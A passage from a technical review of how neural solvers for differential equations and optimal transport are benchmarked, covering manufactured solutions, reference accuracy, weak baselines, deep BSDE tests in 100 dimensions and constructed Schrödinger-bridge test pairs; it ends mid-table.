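so f is the heating that would produce u. The actual recipe adds up several such products with random amplitudes, frequencies and phases. The network receives the heating f and the starting profile, and it has to return u at all 128 positions and 128 times. For each equation, Sojitra and San made 1,024 training pairs and 32 held-out pairs and trained a Fourier neural operator. Training also penalised any mismatch between the residual of the output and f.

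To solve the original equation, a user sets f to zero. Sojitra and San tested this on starting profiles made of one, two or three sine waves. They compared the results with exact formulas for the heat and advection equations, and with a high-resolution conventional solver for the other two. The errors below are relative to the size of the solution.

| Equation | One wave | Two waves | Three waves |
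|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.7% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Advection | 2.1% | 8.0% | 12.4% |
| Burgers | 5.4% | 11.9% | 12.6% |
| Diffusion–reaction | 3.5% | 4.4% | 5.9% |

Sojitra and San call this strong accuracy. It is striking that the networks work at all, since training had always included some forcing and the test had none. But the advection equation only moves the starting profile along at constant speed, so 12 per cent is a large error. Sojitra and San did not train the same network on a solver's output for comparison, so we cannot tell from the table how much of the error comes from the manufactured data and how much from the network.

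These tests are more informative than the 32 held-out pairs would be. A numerical analyst does not use sin(πx) to write a bar program, so the sine can serve as an independent check of it. The held-out manufactured pairs come from the same random recipe as the training pairs, so a network could learn patterns in the recipe, such as answers that always oscillate in time, and score well on the held-out pairs while failing on a bar that only cools.

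Held-out pairs can also share mistakes with the training pairs. If the code that computes f uses the wrong diffusivity, every pair obeys the wrong equation, and the network learns that equation and still does well on the held-out pairs. The same mistake would make a correct conventional solver fail its convergence test, which is how errors in source terms are normally found. Comparing the network's output for f = 0 with the exact cooling formula would expose the mistake, because the formula does not come from the faulty code.

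### When another solver supplies the answers

Most benchmarks for neural operators use references computed by conventional solvers. Takamoto and colleagues released PDEBench in 2022 with fixed datasets for a wide range of time-dependent equations. In *FD-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) credit PDEBench with introducing standardised datasets to the field, and they reproduce 89 published methods on ten flow problems. For three of these problems, they simulate the fluid as moving particles and average the particle velocities onto a grid, which smooths the reference somewhat.

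*APEBench* (Koehler, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) provides the solver, so users can regenerate the data in seconds. The suite has 46 scenarios in one, two and three dimensions. Its solver writes the state as a sum of waves. If the equation is linear with constant coefficients, each wave evolves by its own formula, as in the sine-wave bar example, and the reference is exact apart from rounding. For nonlinear equations, such as Burgers', the solver has to approximate the nonlinear part step by step. The method requires periodic boundaries, where whatever leaves one side re-enters at the other, so the suite contains no flows past walls.

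The emulators in APEBench predict the next state from the current one, repeatedly, for many steps. The smallest has only two adjustable weights and predicts each point's next value from its current value and one neighbour's. The upwind scheme is a classical choice of these weights for the advection equation. The trained weights gave smaller errors than the upwind scheme for the first 13 steps, then the emulator diverged. When Koehler and colleagues trained it on runs of 20 steps, it was still more accurate than the upwind scheme after 30. Its error on the first step was 11 per cent higher, however, so a score based on one step alone would have ranked the version that fails sooner above it.

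One prediction of classical theory carries over to these networks. If a wave moves two and a half grid cells per step, a network that uses only two cells to either side lacks the information to predict it, and in the experiments such networks diverged almost at once. Some networks that used enough cells also failed at the highest speed, though one of them improved greatly after training over several steps.

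Error in a computed reference limits how far a network's score against it can be trusted. If the network differs from the reference by e and the reference differs from the truth by r, the network's true error lies between |e − r| and e + r. When e is much larger than r, the score is nearly right. When they are similar, the score is a poor guide to the true error and can rank solvers in the wrong order. On ten intervals, the correct bar program gave temperatures 0.83 per cent too high. If that output were the reference, a network that copied it would score zero error, while one that returned the exact temperature would appear to have an error of about 0.8 per cent.

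Koehler and Thuerey (2025) show in *Neural Emulator Superiority* that a network can be more accurate than the solver that generated its training data. One of their solvers for Burgers' equation stops its iterative routine too early, so the steep front travels at the wrong speed. They trained a network on only the first, smooth states from this solver and let it predict the rest. For a certain number of steps, the network's front stayed closer to a fully converged solver's front than the training solver's did. They suggest that the network learned the smooth motion, where the solver's error is small, and applied it to the steep front. A benchmark that used the unconverged solver as its reference would have counted this improvement as error.

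They say that this happens only for some equations, architectures and numbers of steps, and only when the training solver is fairly inaccurate. They also cite a study by Mohan and colleagues that found the opposite, with networks learning the errors in their data. They propose testing against a more accurate solver than the one used for training. In his doctoral thesis, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), Köhler argues for distinguishing the roles that a solver plays in work on emulators. The same program may generate the training data, supply the test answers and serve as the baseline that the network has to beat, and its errors matter differently in each role.

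The choice of test problems matters as much as the quality of the reference solution. Huang and colleagues compared published result tables and found that the Fourier neural operator beats a U-Net, a convolutional network originally designed for images, on all eleven tasks in PDEBench, but on only 43 per cent of tasks in CFDBench and 20 per cent in APEBench. In PINNacle, a benchmark for PINNs, eight of eleven methods came first on at least one of 18 tasks. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), was 0.10 for PINNacle. A good score on one suite is therefore weak evidence of how well a solver will do on an equation that the suite does not include.

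### Speed at equal accuracy

The main advantage claimed for learned solvers is speed, and testing that claim also requires known answers. A conventional solver can always run faster on a coarser grid with a larger error, so comparing run times means little without measuring both solvers' errors against a more accurate reference.

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how often researchers properly compare learned solvers with standard numerical methods. They searched for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed with that of a standard method, excluding PINNs, which they regard as already known to be slower. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed to beat the standard method and four reported doing worse.

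They applied two rules to the 76 articles. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be efficient for that equation. They judged that 60 of the 76 (79 per cent) broke at least one rule and so used what they call a weak baseline. Two more were doubtful. These were their own judgements, but when they were unsure whether an article had followed a rule, they gave it the benefit of the doubt.

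McGreivy and Hakim also reran ten results with stronger baselines. In nine cases the stronger baseline was at least a hundred times faster than the original one, and in seven it beat the learned solver. The best-known case where the learned solver was still faster is the Fourier neural operator. On a fluid-flow problem, it had been up to a thousand times faster than a conventional program on a 64 × 64 grid. When McGreivy and Hakim replaced that program with a more efficient one on a 7 × 7 grid, the network was still faster, but by a much smaller factor.

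Even a fair comparison of running times leaves out the cost of making the training data and training the network. Huang and colleagues work out how many problems a user must solve before a learned solver saves any time:

N* = (cost of training data + cost of training) / (conventional cost per problem − network's cost per problem)

In the Fourier neural operator's fluid-flow demonstration, the network was 440 times faster per flow than the conventional program. Generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours, so the network saves time only after roughly 20,000 flows. The application needed 30,000, which would have taken the conventional program just over 18 hours, so the overall speedup was only about 1.5 times.

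In their own Darcy experiment, they matched each network with the coarsest conventional grid that was at least as accurate. With 1,000 training solutions, the network broke even after about 31,000 problems on a 64 × 64 grid and about 920,000 on a 512 × 512 grid. Finer grids made the network slower but no more accurate, so a coarse conventional solve could still match it. The experiment covered only one equation, and the network was not tuned. The hardware, however, favoured the network, which ran on a graphics card while the conventional solver ran on a single processor core.

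Their review goes on to sort the evidence for learned solvers into five levels:

- the training loss
- the error on problems like the training ones, measured against an independent reference
- the error on problems that differ from the training ones in the way the intended use will
- a comparison with a well-tuned conventional solver at equal accuracy
- performance inside the real workflow, with error control or a conventional solver to fall back on

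They hold that evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. By this standard, held-out manufactured pairs barely reach the second level, because their answers are generated the same way as the training data. Sojitra and San's unforced tests get part of the way to the third level.

Huang and colleagues treat claims about what a network has learned internally separately from its accuracy, and their rerun of GON shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the right function. GON is built around a Green's function, which gives the effect at one point of a unit of heat supplied at another. For the steadily warmed bar, a unit of heat at y raises the temperature at x by x(1 − y) when x is to the left of y. This function is symmetric in x and y and is zero at both ends of the bar. GON's designers claim that users can work out the physics from the function it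 learns. Huang and colleagues tested this on a problem with a known Green's function. The trained network predicted the solutions with a test error of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, but the Green's function it learned was not symmetric, was not zero at the boundary, and differed from the true one by 30 to 47 per cent.

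## Benchmarks for solvers of high-dimensional PDEs and SDEs

The equations so far had at most three space variables, so a conventional solver on a fine grid could supply the reference. Some equations have hundreds of variables. The price of a contract that pays out according to 100 share prices satisfies a PDE with one variable for each share, and Schrödinger's equation has three for every electron in a molecule. Grid solvers cannot run on such problems, so learned solvers have the most to offer there and are also the hardest to check.

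### Why grids fail

The bar program needed ten intervals, and so nine interior points, to come within 1 per cent. With ten intervals along each of 100 axes, a grid has 9¹⁰⁰ interior points, about 3 × 10⁹⁵, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even two points per axis would make about 10³⁰ points. The mathematician Richard Bellman called this growth in the number of points with dimension the curse of dimensionality.

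Random sampling avoids the problem when the equation is linear. The Feynman–Kac formula gives the solution at a point as the average, over random paths starting there, of the known value where each path ends. A path through 100 dimensions takes about 100 times as much arithmetic as a path through one. If the equation is nonlinear, the formula contains the unknown solution, so averaging alone no longer gives the answer.

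### Training on the end condition

E, Han and Jentzen (2017), in *Deep learning-based numerical methods for high-dimensional parabolic partial differential equations*, derived a way round this, now called the deep BSDE method. The survey *Algorithms for Solving High Dimensional PDEs* (2020) calls it the first deep-learning algorithm for general nonlinear parabolic equations (the family that includes the heat equation) in high dimensions. In its simplest form it solves

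∂u/∂t + ½Δu + f(u, ∇u) = 0, with u(T, x) = g(x)

Here Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u along each coordinate, ∇u is the gradient (the list of first derivatives), and f is the nonlinear part. The user knows the solution at the final time T, as a bank knows what a contract pays on its last day, and wants to find the solution at time 0.

Let a point start at the place of interest and wander at random. A stochastic differential equation, or SDE, describes such a path. Write Y for the value of u at the wandering point. Itô's lemma, the chain rule for random paths, says how Y changes in a short time Δt while the point moves by ΔW:

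change in Y = −f Δt + ∇u · ΔW

For every path, Y at time T must equal g at the path's endpoint. An equation along random paths with an end condition like this is called a backward stochastic differential equation (BSDE), and its solution gives the solution of the PDE.

The deep BSDE method treats the unknown starting value of Y as a single trainable number and uses a small network at each time step to supply the gradient. It draws a batch of random paths, steps Y forward along each, and trains to reduce the average squared difference between the final value of Y and g. The method requires no solved examples because the program can generate new paths as needed, as Han, Jentzen and E (2025) point out in *A brief review of the Deep BSDE method*.

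A case with one variable shows how the end condition fixes the starting value. Take f = 0, g(x) = x², T = 1 and a start at x = 0. The solution is u = x² + 1 − t, so the right answer is 1 and the gradient is 2x. If the networks have learned this gradient exactly and the starting number is y, then with 20 time steps the average squared miss is

(y − 1)² + 0.1

This is smallest at y = 1, the right answer. The 0.1 comes from dividing the path into 20 steps and would remain even if everything had been learned perfectly, so the size of the training loss is a poor guide to the error in y.

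If the networks had learned nothing and returned zero everywhere, the average squared error would be (y − 1)² + 2, which is also smallest at y = 1. For a linear equation with f = 0, the starting value is correct however bad the gradient is. The gradient affects the answer only through the nonlinear term, so a test of the method is informative only if that term matters.

### Three tests in 100 dimensions

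In *Solving High-Dimensional Partial Differential Equations Using Deep Learning*, Han, Jentzen and E (2017) tested the method on three equations, each with 100 space variables, and took the right answer for each from a different source.

The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation gives the lowest cost of steering a randomly jolted particle, where the cost is the steering effort plus a term that depends on the particle's final position. A change of variable makes this version of the equation linear, so its solution has an exact formula. The formula contains an average over random final positions, which a computer can estimate by sampling.

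The Allen–Cahn equation describes how mixtures separate into phases, and its nonlinear term is −u³. The test problem had no known formula for its solution, so Han and colleagues computed a reference solution with branching diffusion, which simulates particles that move randomly and split in a pattern that reproduces the nonlinear term. They add that this method has limited use because its results can blow up in finite time.

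The third equation prices a contract that pays the lowest of 100 share prices after a year and whose issuer may default. The risk of default rises as the contract's value falls, which makes the equation nonlinear. The reference came from the multilevel Picard method, which repeatedly puts an approximate solution into the nonlinear formula to get a better one, using random sampling at every stage.

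| Equation | Source of the reference | Reference | Deep BSDE error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman | Exact formula | – | 0.17% | 330 s |
| Allen–Cahn | Branching diffusion | 0.0528 | 0.30% | 647 s |
| Black–Scholes with default risk | Multilevel Picard | 57.300 | 0.46% | 1,607 s |

The errors are averages over five runs. For each equation, the error is measured for the solution at a single time and a single point. For the contract, this is today's price when each of the 100 shares trades at 100. Han and colleagues also plotted the HJB solution for different control strengths and the Allen–Cahn solution at the origin over time, but they never compared the solution with a reference away from the starting point.

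### Getting the same answers by hand

It is possible to get close to all three references with a pocket calculator. The arithmetic below is not from Han and colleagues.

In the HJB test, the final cost is ln((1 + |x|²)/2), where |x|² is the squared distance from the origin, a sum of 100 squares. The particle starts at the origin and each square averages 2 by the end, so the sum averages 200. The standard deviation of each square is 141 per cent of its mean, but that of the sum is only 14 per cent of its mean, and taking the logarithm reduces the variation further. Replacing |x|² by its mean gives ln(201/2) = 4.610, which is 0.4 per cent above the sampled reference of 4.5901 that *Deep-Control BSDE* (Wang and Wang, 2026) uses for the same problem. One correction for the variance brings the estimate to 4.5906, about 0.01 per cent above the reference.

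In the Allen–Cahn test, u is about 0.05, so u³ is only about 1/400 of u. Without the cubic term, the solution spreads out and grows by a factor of e⁰·³ over the 0.3 units of time. Putting the mean of |x|², which is 60, into the starting function 1/(2 + 0.4|x|²) gives an estimate of e⁰·³/26 = 0.0519. Correcting for the variance of |x|² multiplies this by 1.017 and gives 0.0528, the same as the reference.

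These shortcuts suggest a baseline for the deep BSDE method in which every gradient network returns zero. Y would then be the same on every path, and training would choose its starting value so that it finished at the average of g. For the contract, the lowest of the 100 prices averages 60.78 after a year, and working back from there with the interest and default terms gives 57.27 today.

| Equation | Answer with zero gradients | Gap from the reference | Deep BSDE error |
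|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman | 4.600 | 0.22% | 0.17% |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.0529 | 0.2% | 0.30% |
| Black–Scholes with default risk | 57.27 | 0.05% | 0.46% |

The Allen–Cahn figure is 0.0529 rather than 0.0528 because it uses the experiment's 20 time steps. The networks in the experiments may well have learned good gradients, but a version that had learned no gradients would have scored about as well on HJB and better on the other two, so these errors don't show whether they did.

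The three tests differ in how well they check the nonlinear term. Leaving out −u³ changes the Allen–Cahn answer by about 0.06 per cent, so a program without that term would pass. Leaving out the HJB equation's nonlinear term changes the answer by 0.22 per cent, which is hard to tell from the method's reported error. Han and colleagues give 60.781 as the price without default risk, but this is the average of the lowest price before discounting for interest. Discounting gives about 59.58, so default risk lowers the price by about 4 per cent, and a program that ignored default risk would fail.

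A user may also need the solution's derivatives as well as its value at one point. In finance, a bank uses the gradient to decide how many of each share to hold against its risk, and the second derivatives to work out how fast those holdings must change. Kapllani and Teng (2024), in *A forward differential deep learning-based algorithm*, worked on an HJB test with 50 variables. Accurate references along whole paths took too long to compute, so they computed the value and its derivatives only at the start, using 50 runs of ten million random samples each. With 64 time steps, a later variant of the deep BSDE method had a typical error of about 0.09 per cent in the value, 18 per cent in the gradient and 128 per cent in the second derivatives. Returning zero for the second derivatives would have given an error of 100 per cent. Kapllani and Teng's own method reduced the three errors to 0.05, 3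 and 30 per cent.

### Effective dimension

The effective dimension of a solution is the smallest number of combinations of the coordinates needed to determine its value. A solution that depends only on the average of the coordinates has effective dimension one, however many coordinates there are.

To see what this does to the equation, write u(t, x) = v(t, s), where s is the average of d coordinates. Moving one coordinate slightly moves s by 1/d as much. Each first derivative of u is therefore 1/d times that of v, and each second derivative is 1/d² times. Adding up d second derivatives gives Δu = (1/d) ∂²v/∂s², and the heat equation ∂u/∂t + ½Δu = 0 becomes

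∂v/∂t + (1/2d) ∂²v/∂s² = 0

This is the equation for a metal bar with a different diffusivity, which the grid program from the first section can solve.

The same happens with nonlinear equations. Burgers-20, one of Wang and Wang's benchmarks, has 20 space variables, and its exact solution is an S-shaped curve in t + s. In terms of s, the equation is

∂v/∂t + 10 ∂²v/∂s² + 20(v − 0.55) ∂v/∂s = 0

Wang and Wang describe the dependence on the average as effectively one-dimensional and offer this as one reason the deep BSDE method does well on this problem.

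The HJB and Allen–Cahn tests also have an effective dimension of one. Their equations treat all directions alike, and their known end or starting values depend only on the distance r from the origin, so the solutions depend only on time and r. The Allen–Cahn equation in 100 dimensions becomes

∂v/∂t = ∂²v/∂r² + (99/r) ∂v/∂r + v − v³

A conventional program could solve this on a few hundred grid points and supply a reference at every distance and time, instead of at one point.

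The network is not given the reduction in advance. It receives 100 separate numbers and has to find the combination that matters, so success on such a problem shows that it can find a simple pattern among many inputs, but is poor evidence about solutions that have no such pattern. High effective dimension does not guarantee a hard test either. The contract on the lowest of 100 shares depends on every price, yet a calculation with a single number came within 0.05 per cent of the reference.

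### Solutions that involve every variable

Hu, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling the Curse of Dimensionality with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, set out to avoid tests that reduce to fewer dimensions. Their manufactured solution, inside a ball of radius 1, is

u(x) = (1 − |x|²) Σ cᵢ sin(xᵢ + cos(xᵢ₊₁) + xᵢ₊₁ cos(xᵢ))

The sum runs over neighbouring pairs of coordinates. The coefficients cᵢ are random, so the solution behaves differently in different directions, and the term for each pair can't be split into separate functions of the two coordinates. The factor (1 − |x|²) makes the solution zero on the surface of the ball, so the boundary values give no information about the interior.

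An ordinary PINN needs a second derivative for every variable to compute the residual, so the memory needed for training grows very large in high dimensions. Hu and colleagues trained a PINN using 100 randomly chosen derivatives at each step, scaled up to account for the rest. They tested it on three equations (Poisson, Allen–Cahn and sine-Gordon), repeated each experiment five times, and measured the error at 20,000 points spread through the ball, a far broader check than a single point. Where an ordinary PINN fitted in memory, the two methods had almost the same error. The ordinary PINN took 30 hours and 57 gigabytes at 5,000 dimensions and ran out of memory at 10,000. The new method solved the 100,000-dimensional problem in 12 hours.

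In very high dimensions, though, this solution becomes simple again. The squared coordinates of a point in the ball sum to at most 1, so each coordinate is about 1/√d in size. With coordinates this small, every sine is close to sin(1), and the whole sum is close to a constant. The network's output formula already includes the factor (1 − |x|²), so a network that returned one well-chosen constant would be nearly right. The last column of the table gives the estimated error of such a network, assuming that the random coefficients add up to about √d, the typical size of their sum.

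| Dimensions | Reported error (Poisson) | Error of a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.72% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.056% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.22% | 0.3% |

At 1,000 dimensions, the trained network was about 50 times more accurate than a constant prediction, which is strong evidence that it had learned how the solution varies. At 100,000 dimensions, the dimension Hu and colleagues give in their abstract, it was hardly better than a constant prediction would typically be, though that run does show that the method fits in memory and trains.

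The test also provides little evidence of how well a solver handles nonlinearity. For this solution, the terms that distinguish the three equations are smaller than Δu by a factor of about d², or 10,000 at 100 dimensions, so all three runs solved practically the same linear problem. Their errors at 100 dimensions were 0.7189, 0.7187 and 0.7192 per cent.

### Six benchmarks and five solvers

Wang and Wang compared their solver, DC-BSDE, with four others on six problems. They ran each solver ten times per problem, with matching random seeds, and fixed the settings before the formal runs.

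The deep BSDE method trains all its time steps together. *Deep backward schemes for high-dimensional nonlinear PDEs* (2019) introduced two schemes, DBDP1 and DBDP2, that start from the known values at the final time and work backwards, training each step to match the one after it. DBDP1 learns the value and the gradient together, while DBDP2 gets the gradient by differentiating the value. Deep Picard Iteration repeatedly fits one network over all times to targets computed from the previous round's network. DC-BSDE also works backwards, but at each step it first estimates the gradient by averaging over random moves and then fits the value.

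The reference is an exact formula along whole paths for two problems and a manufactured solution for two others. For the HJB problem from Han and colleagues, it is a sampled value at one point, and for their Allen–Cahn problem, it is a branching-diffusion value at one point. The table reports the difference from that single value for these last two problems, and the root-mean-square error along random paths for the rest.

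| Problem (dimensions) | DC-BSDE | Deep BSDE | DBDP1 | DBDP2 | Deep Picard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HJB-Quadratic (50) | 0.117 | 2.32 | 20.2 | 20.3 | 12.0 (5 of 10 runs) |
| HJB from Han and colleagues (100) | 0.00075 | 0.0093 | 3.99 | 0.0102 | 0.917 (1 of 10 runs) |
| Allen–Cahn (100) | 0.00010 | 0.00029 | 0.00023 | 0.00015 | 0.00068 |
| Burgers-20 (20) | 0.0108 | 0.0091 | 0.0664 | 0.0611 | 0.0030 |
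| Quadratic-gradient (100) | 0.037 | 0.187 | 0.073 | 0.070 | 0.094 |
| Reaction–diffusion (100) | 0.0041 | 0.0129 | 0.067 | 0.061 | 0.0128 |

The Allen–Cahn problem barely separates the solvers. The top four come within 0.6 per cent of the reference on average, and the deep BSDE method's error varies between runs by as much as its mean. With 20 time steps, the discretized equation has a solution of about 0.0529, which is 0.0001 above the reference. This accounts for the entire error of DC-BSDE, the most accurate solver, so that error doesn't measure how well its networks perform.

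The older HJB problem has a similar weakness. A solver that dropped the nonlinear term would be off by 0.0101, while the deep BSDE method is off by 0.0093 and DBDP2 by 0.0102. Only DC-BSDE clearly beats this baseline. DBDP1 is off by 3.99 on an answer of 4.59, and it reached nearly the same wrong answer in all ten runs, with its error varying by less than 0.0001.

HJB-Quadratic is the same equation on a different time scale, with half as many variables and a final cost of |x|² instead of a logarithm. Its solution also depends only on time and distance from the origin, but the nonlinear term now has a large effect, lowering the correct value at the start from 50 to 27.5. The errors range from 0.12 to 20, on a solution that averages about 32 along the paths. Effective dimension is only part of what makes a benchmark hard, since both HJB problems have an effective dimension of one but HJB-Quadratic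 is far better at exposing a bad solver.

The deep BSDE method beats DC-BSDE on Burgers-20, reversing the ranking, and Deep Picard Iteration beats both by a wide margin. Wang and Wang's explanation, that the solution is effectively one-dimensional, is incomplete. By the formulas in their appendix, all six solutions depend only on time and one combination of the variables. In the reaction–diffusion problem that combination is the sum of the coordinates, much as in Burgers-20, yet DC-BSDE wins there. The ranking also depends on the error measure, since DC-BSDE's gradient error on Burgers-20 was less than half that of the deep BSDE method.

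Deep Picard Iteration completed all 60 of its runs, but Wang and Wang later found that many had diverged. Only five of the ten runs on HJB-Quadratic and one of the ten on the older HJB problem passed their stability check. The errors in the table are large even though they are averaged over only the runs that passed, which makes the method look more accurate than it was. Wang and Wang suggest that the squared gradient in these equations amplifies errors from one round to the next.

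Some of DC-BSDE's lead comes from using information about the solution. The program checks for mirror symmetry and, if it finds any, forces the answer to be the same at x and −x. Without this step, its error on HJB-Quadratic was ten times larger, about 1.2, though still half that of the deep BSDE method. The program also fits an explicit formula, built partly from features of the equation, before a network adds corrections. Without the formula, its errors on the two manufactured problems were 1.9 and 4.8 times larger, which would put it level with DBDP2 on the quadratic-gradient problem and behind the deep BSDE method on reaction–diffusion. Using known structure is legitimate, but the lead is likely to be smaller on equations without such structure.

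### A wrong answer in one dimension

Some of the most useful evidence about these methods comes from a problem with a single space variable. Kapllani and Teng (2020), in *Deep learning algorithms for solving high dimensional nonlinear backward stochastic differential equations*, took it from the work that introduced the DBDP schemes. Its exact solution is

u(t, x) = e^((T−t)/2) cos(x)

and with T = 2 and a start at x = 1, the right answer is e × cos(1) = 1.4687.

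Kapllani and Teng ran each solver ten times with 120, 160, 200 and 240 time steps. The deep BSDE method diverged at every setting. The variant that later had trouble with derivatives in 50 dimensions converged to the wrong value. Even with 240 steps, its average error was 0.446, or 30 per cent, because training had settled in a poor local minimum. Giving it a recurrent network did not help. Kapllani and Teng's own method had an error of 5 per cent. They report that a DBDP scheme was even more accurate, though they expect it to need much more computation.

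The divergence is obvious, but the 30 per cent error is more dangerous because a user who didn't know the value 1.4687 would have seen only a training run that stabilized.

The deep BSDE method looked much better on the same problem with 100 variables and T = 1, where it was off by about 0.06 on an answer of 1.4217, or 4 per cent. Kapllani and Teng suggest two possible reasons, the shorter time and the smaller random moves, since each coordinate's moves shrink as 1/√d. The smaller moves do not explain the improvement, because the solution depends only on the sum of the coordinates, and the sum of 100 moves of that size spreads exactly as much as one full-sized move. In the form of the equation that Kapllani and Teng printed in 2024, the 100-variable version reduces to the one-variable problem, with a start at 100 instead of 1. The shorter time is the more likely explanation, and the method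 diverged again with 100 variables and T = 2.

*Deep multi-step mixed algorithm for high dimensional non-linear PDEs and associated BSDEs* (2023) also reports that the deep BSDE method fails to converge in one example when the time horizon T is large, and attributes the failure to the number of time steps. On a different one-variable problem, with 60 steps and an exact answer of 1.3776, the method's error was only 0.49 per cent, compared with 0.41 and 0.29 per cent for two rival methods.

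Researchers cannot yet predict from theory which runs will fail. Han and colleagues write in their 2025 review that essentially all deep-learning methods for PDEs still lack a complete proof of convergence. The hardest part, showing that training finds good parameters, is unsolved even for equations with one variable.

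## Constructed answers for solvers that learn probability distributions

The solvers in the earlier sections return a number or a function, such as a price or a temperature profile. Others return a rule for turning one probability distribution into another. For example, an image generator turns random noise into pictures of faces, and biologists use similar programs to work out how cells sampled on one day developed into cells sampled on another. Many different rules turn the same noise into the same faces, so realistic output does not show that a solver found the intended rule.

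### Transport and bridges

Suppose sand heaped with distribution P has to be moved into different heaps with distribution Q. A map T sends the grain at x to T(x). Of all the maps that turn P into Q, the optimal transport map has the smallest average of ½|x − T(x)|².

The Schrödinger bridge, which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger posed in 1931, is a version with random paths. Particles start out distributed as P and jitter at random, with variance ε per unit of time. Left alone for one unit of time, they would end up as a blurred copy of P. Suppose they turn up distributed as Q instead. The bridge is the random process that starts at P, ends at Q and otherwise departs as little as possible from pure jitter. It obeys a stochastic differential equation,

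dX = v(X, t) dt + √ε dW

and the solver has to find the drift v, which steers the particles.

The joint distribution of the bridge's start points x and end points y also solves the entropic optimal transport problem. It minimises the average of ½|x − y|² minus ε times the average entropy, or spread, of the destinations y of particles that start at the same x. Each path is Brownian motion pinned at its start and end points. Particles that start at the same place end up close together when ε is small, while a particle's destination hardly depends on where it started when ε is large.

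For a long time, researchers had exact answers in only a few cases. *Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?* (Korotin, Genevay and colleagues, 2021) lists three for optimal transport: finite sets of points, distributions along a line, and Gaussians with their close relatives. For the Schrödinger bridge between continuous distributions, exact answers existed only for Gaussians, according to *Building the Bridge of Schrödinger* (Gushchin, Kolesov and colleagues, 2023). Gaussians make a weak test because the optimal map from one to another is linear, so a solver that could represent only linear maps would pass.

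### Slopes of convex functions

An optimal map on a line is easy to recognise. If two grains start at a < b and their destinations are c < d, sending a to c and b to d costs (b − a)(d − c) less than sending a to d and b to c. Grains therefore never cross under the best map, so T(x) increases with x. An increasing function is the slope of a convex (bowl-shaped) function. Brenier's theorem extends this to any number of dimensions, where the gradient of a convex function is the optimal map from any smooth starting distribution to the distribution it produces.

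So a tester can choose the map first. For example, the slope of x²/2 + x⁴/4 is x + x³, which moves a point at 1 to 2 and a point at 2 to 10. Applying this map to any P gives a Q for which the map is optimal.

Korotin and colleagues took a mixture of three Gaussians as P. Using an existing solver, W2, they trained two neural networks that are convex by design to carry P to two different mixtures of ten Gaussians. They then averaged the networks and defined Q as the distribution produced by applying the gradient of the average to P. This gradient is exactly optimal for carrying P to Q however badly the training went, so the training only had to produce an interesting Q.

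The solver's error is the average squared distance between its destinations and the true ones, as a percentage of the variance of Q. One baseline sends every point to the mean of Q, which scores 100 per cent. Another is the optimal linear map between Gaussians with the same means and covariances as P and Q.

| Solver | 2 dimensions | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2 (convex networks) | 0.1% | 3.3% | 7.2% | 2.7% |
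| MM (two competing networks) | 0.1% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 4.1% |
| MM-B (searches within small batches) | 0.1% | 6.4% | 13.9% | 22.5% |
| LS (adds a smoothing penalty) | 5.0% | 31.7% | 40.1% | 54.7% |
| QC (learns from small matching problems) | 1.5% | 47.2% | 75.2% | 88.2% |
| Linear baseline | 14.1% | 41.6% | 63.9% | 67.4% |

Nearly every solver looks good in two dimensions, but by 16 dimensions QC is worse than the linear baseline. MM's figure at 256 dimensions comes from a run that got close to the answer and then diverged.

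QC did even worse on a second set of pairs, built from 64 × 64 pictures of faces. Its error was 95 per cent on one pair and far above 100 per cent on the other two. Yet when Korotin and colleagues used the solvers to train image generators, QC produced good faces, and W2, one of the accurate solvers, produced the worst. They suspect that QC in practice minimises some other measure of difference between distributions, and they attribute W2's poor pictures to its convex network design. Good generated pictures were therefore not evidence that a solver had solved the transport problem.

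Korotin and colleagues used W2 to help build the test, so they warn that the results might slightly favour solvers based on convex networks. The advantage looks small, since MM, whose networks could be non-convex, had less than half of W2's error at 64 dimensions. A version of MM trained with P and Q swapped, which used a quite different network design, had the lowest error on all three face pairs.

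### Rewards for arriving

Brenier's theorem doesn't cover the bridge, whose particles have random destinations, so Gushchin and colleagues needed another construction. Their proof amounts to an argument about rewards. Choose any function f and pay each particle f(y) for arriving at y. For each starting point x, find the spread of destinations that minimises the average cost, minus the average reward, minus ε times the entropy. The answer is a formula, with the probability of arriving at y proportional to

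exp((f(y) − ½|x − y|²) / ε)

Let Q be the distribution of the points where particles arrive. Every plan that carries P to Q has the same total reward, because the reward depends only on where particles arrive. If another such plan had a lower cost after subtracting the entropy term, it would go below the minimum for some starting point, which is impossible. So the constructed plan is optimal for P and Q.

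Choosing f so that exp(f/ε) is a sum of Gaussian functions makes sampling easy, because the destinations from each starting point then follow a mixture of Gaussians. This choice also gives a formula for the drift.

In one dimension with ε = 1, let exp(f(y)) be the sum of two bell curves, e^(−(y−2)²/2) + e^(−(y+2)²/2). By the formula, a particle that starts at x arrives near x/2 + 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), and otherwise near x/2 − 1, with variance ½ around either point. A particle that starts at 1 lands near 1.5 with probability 88 per cent and near −0.5 with probability 12 per cent. Its average destination is 1.26, so its initial drift is 0.26 to the right.

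Suppose half the particles start at 1 and half at −1. The arrivals then form four humps, two large ones at ±1.5 and two small ones at ±0.5, with an overall variance of 2.51. A solver would receive only unpaired samples of the starts and arrivals, and would have to recover the 88 and 12 per cent from them.

A solver could ignore where each particle starts and send it to a random point drawn from the four humps, and its arrivals would still have exactly the right distribution. To catch this, Gushchin and colleagues measure two errors. The target error compares all of a solver's arrivals with Q. The plan error compares the arrivals from each starting point with the true arrivals from that point and averages over starting points. Both use only means and covariances and are percentages of the variance of Q. In the example, the solver that ignores starting points has a target error of zero and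 a plan error of 79 per cent.

They ran nine solvers on pairs in up to 128 dimensions. The results for ε = 1 in 16 dimensions cover eight of them. The ninth, LSOT, has no scores because it learns only average destinations.

| Solver | Target error | Plan error |
|---|---|---|
| MLE-SB | 0.09% | 9.1% |
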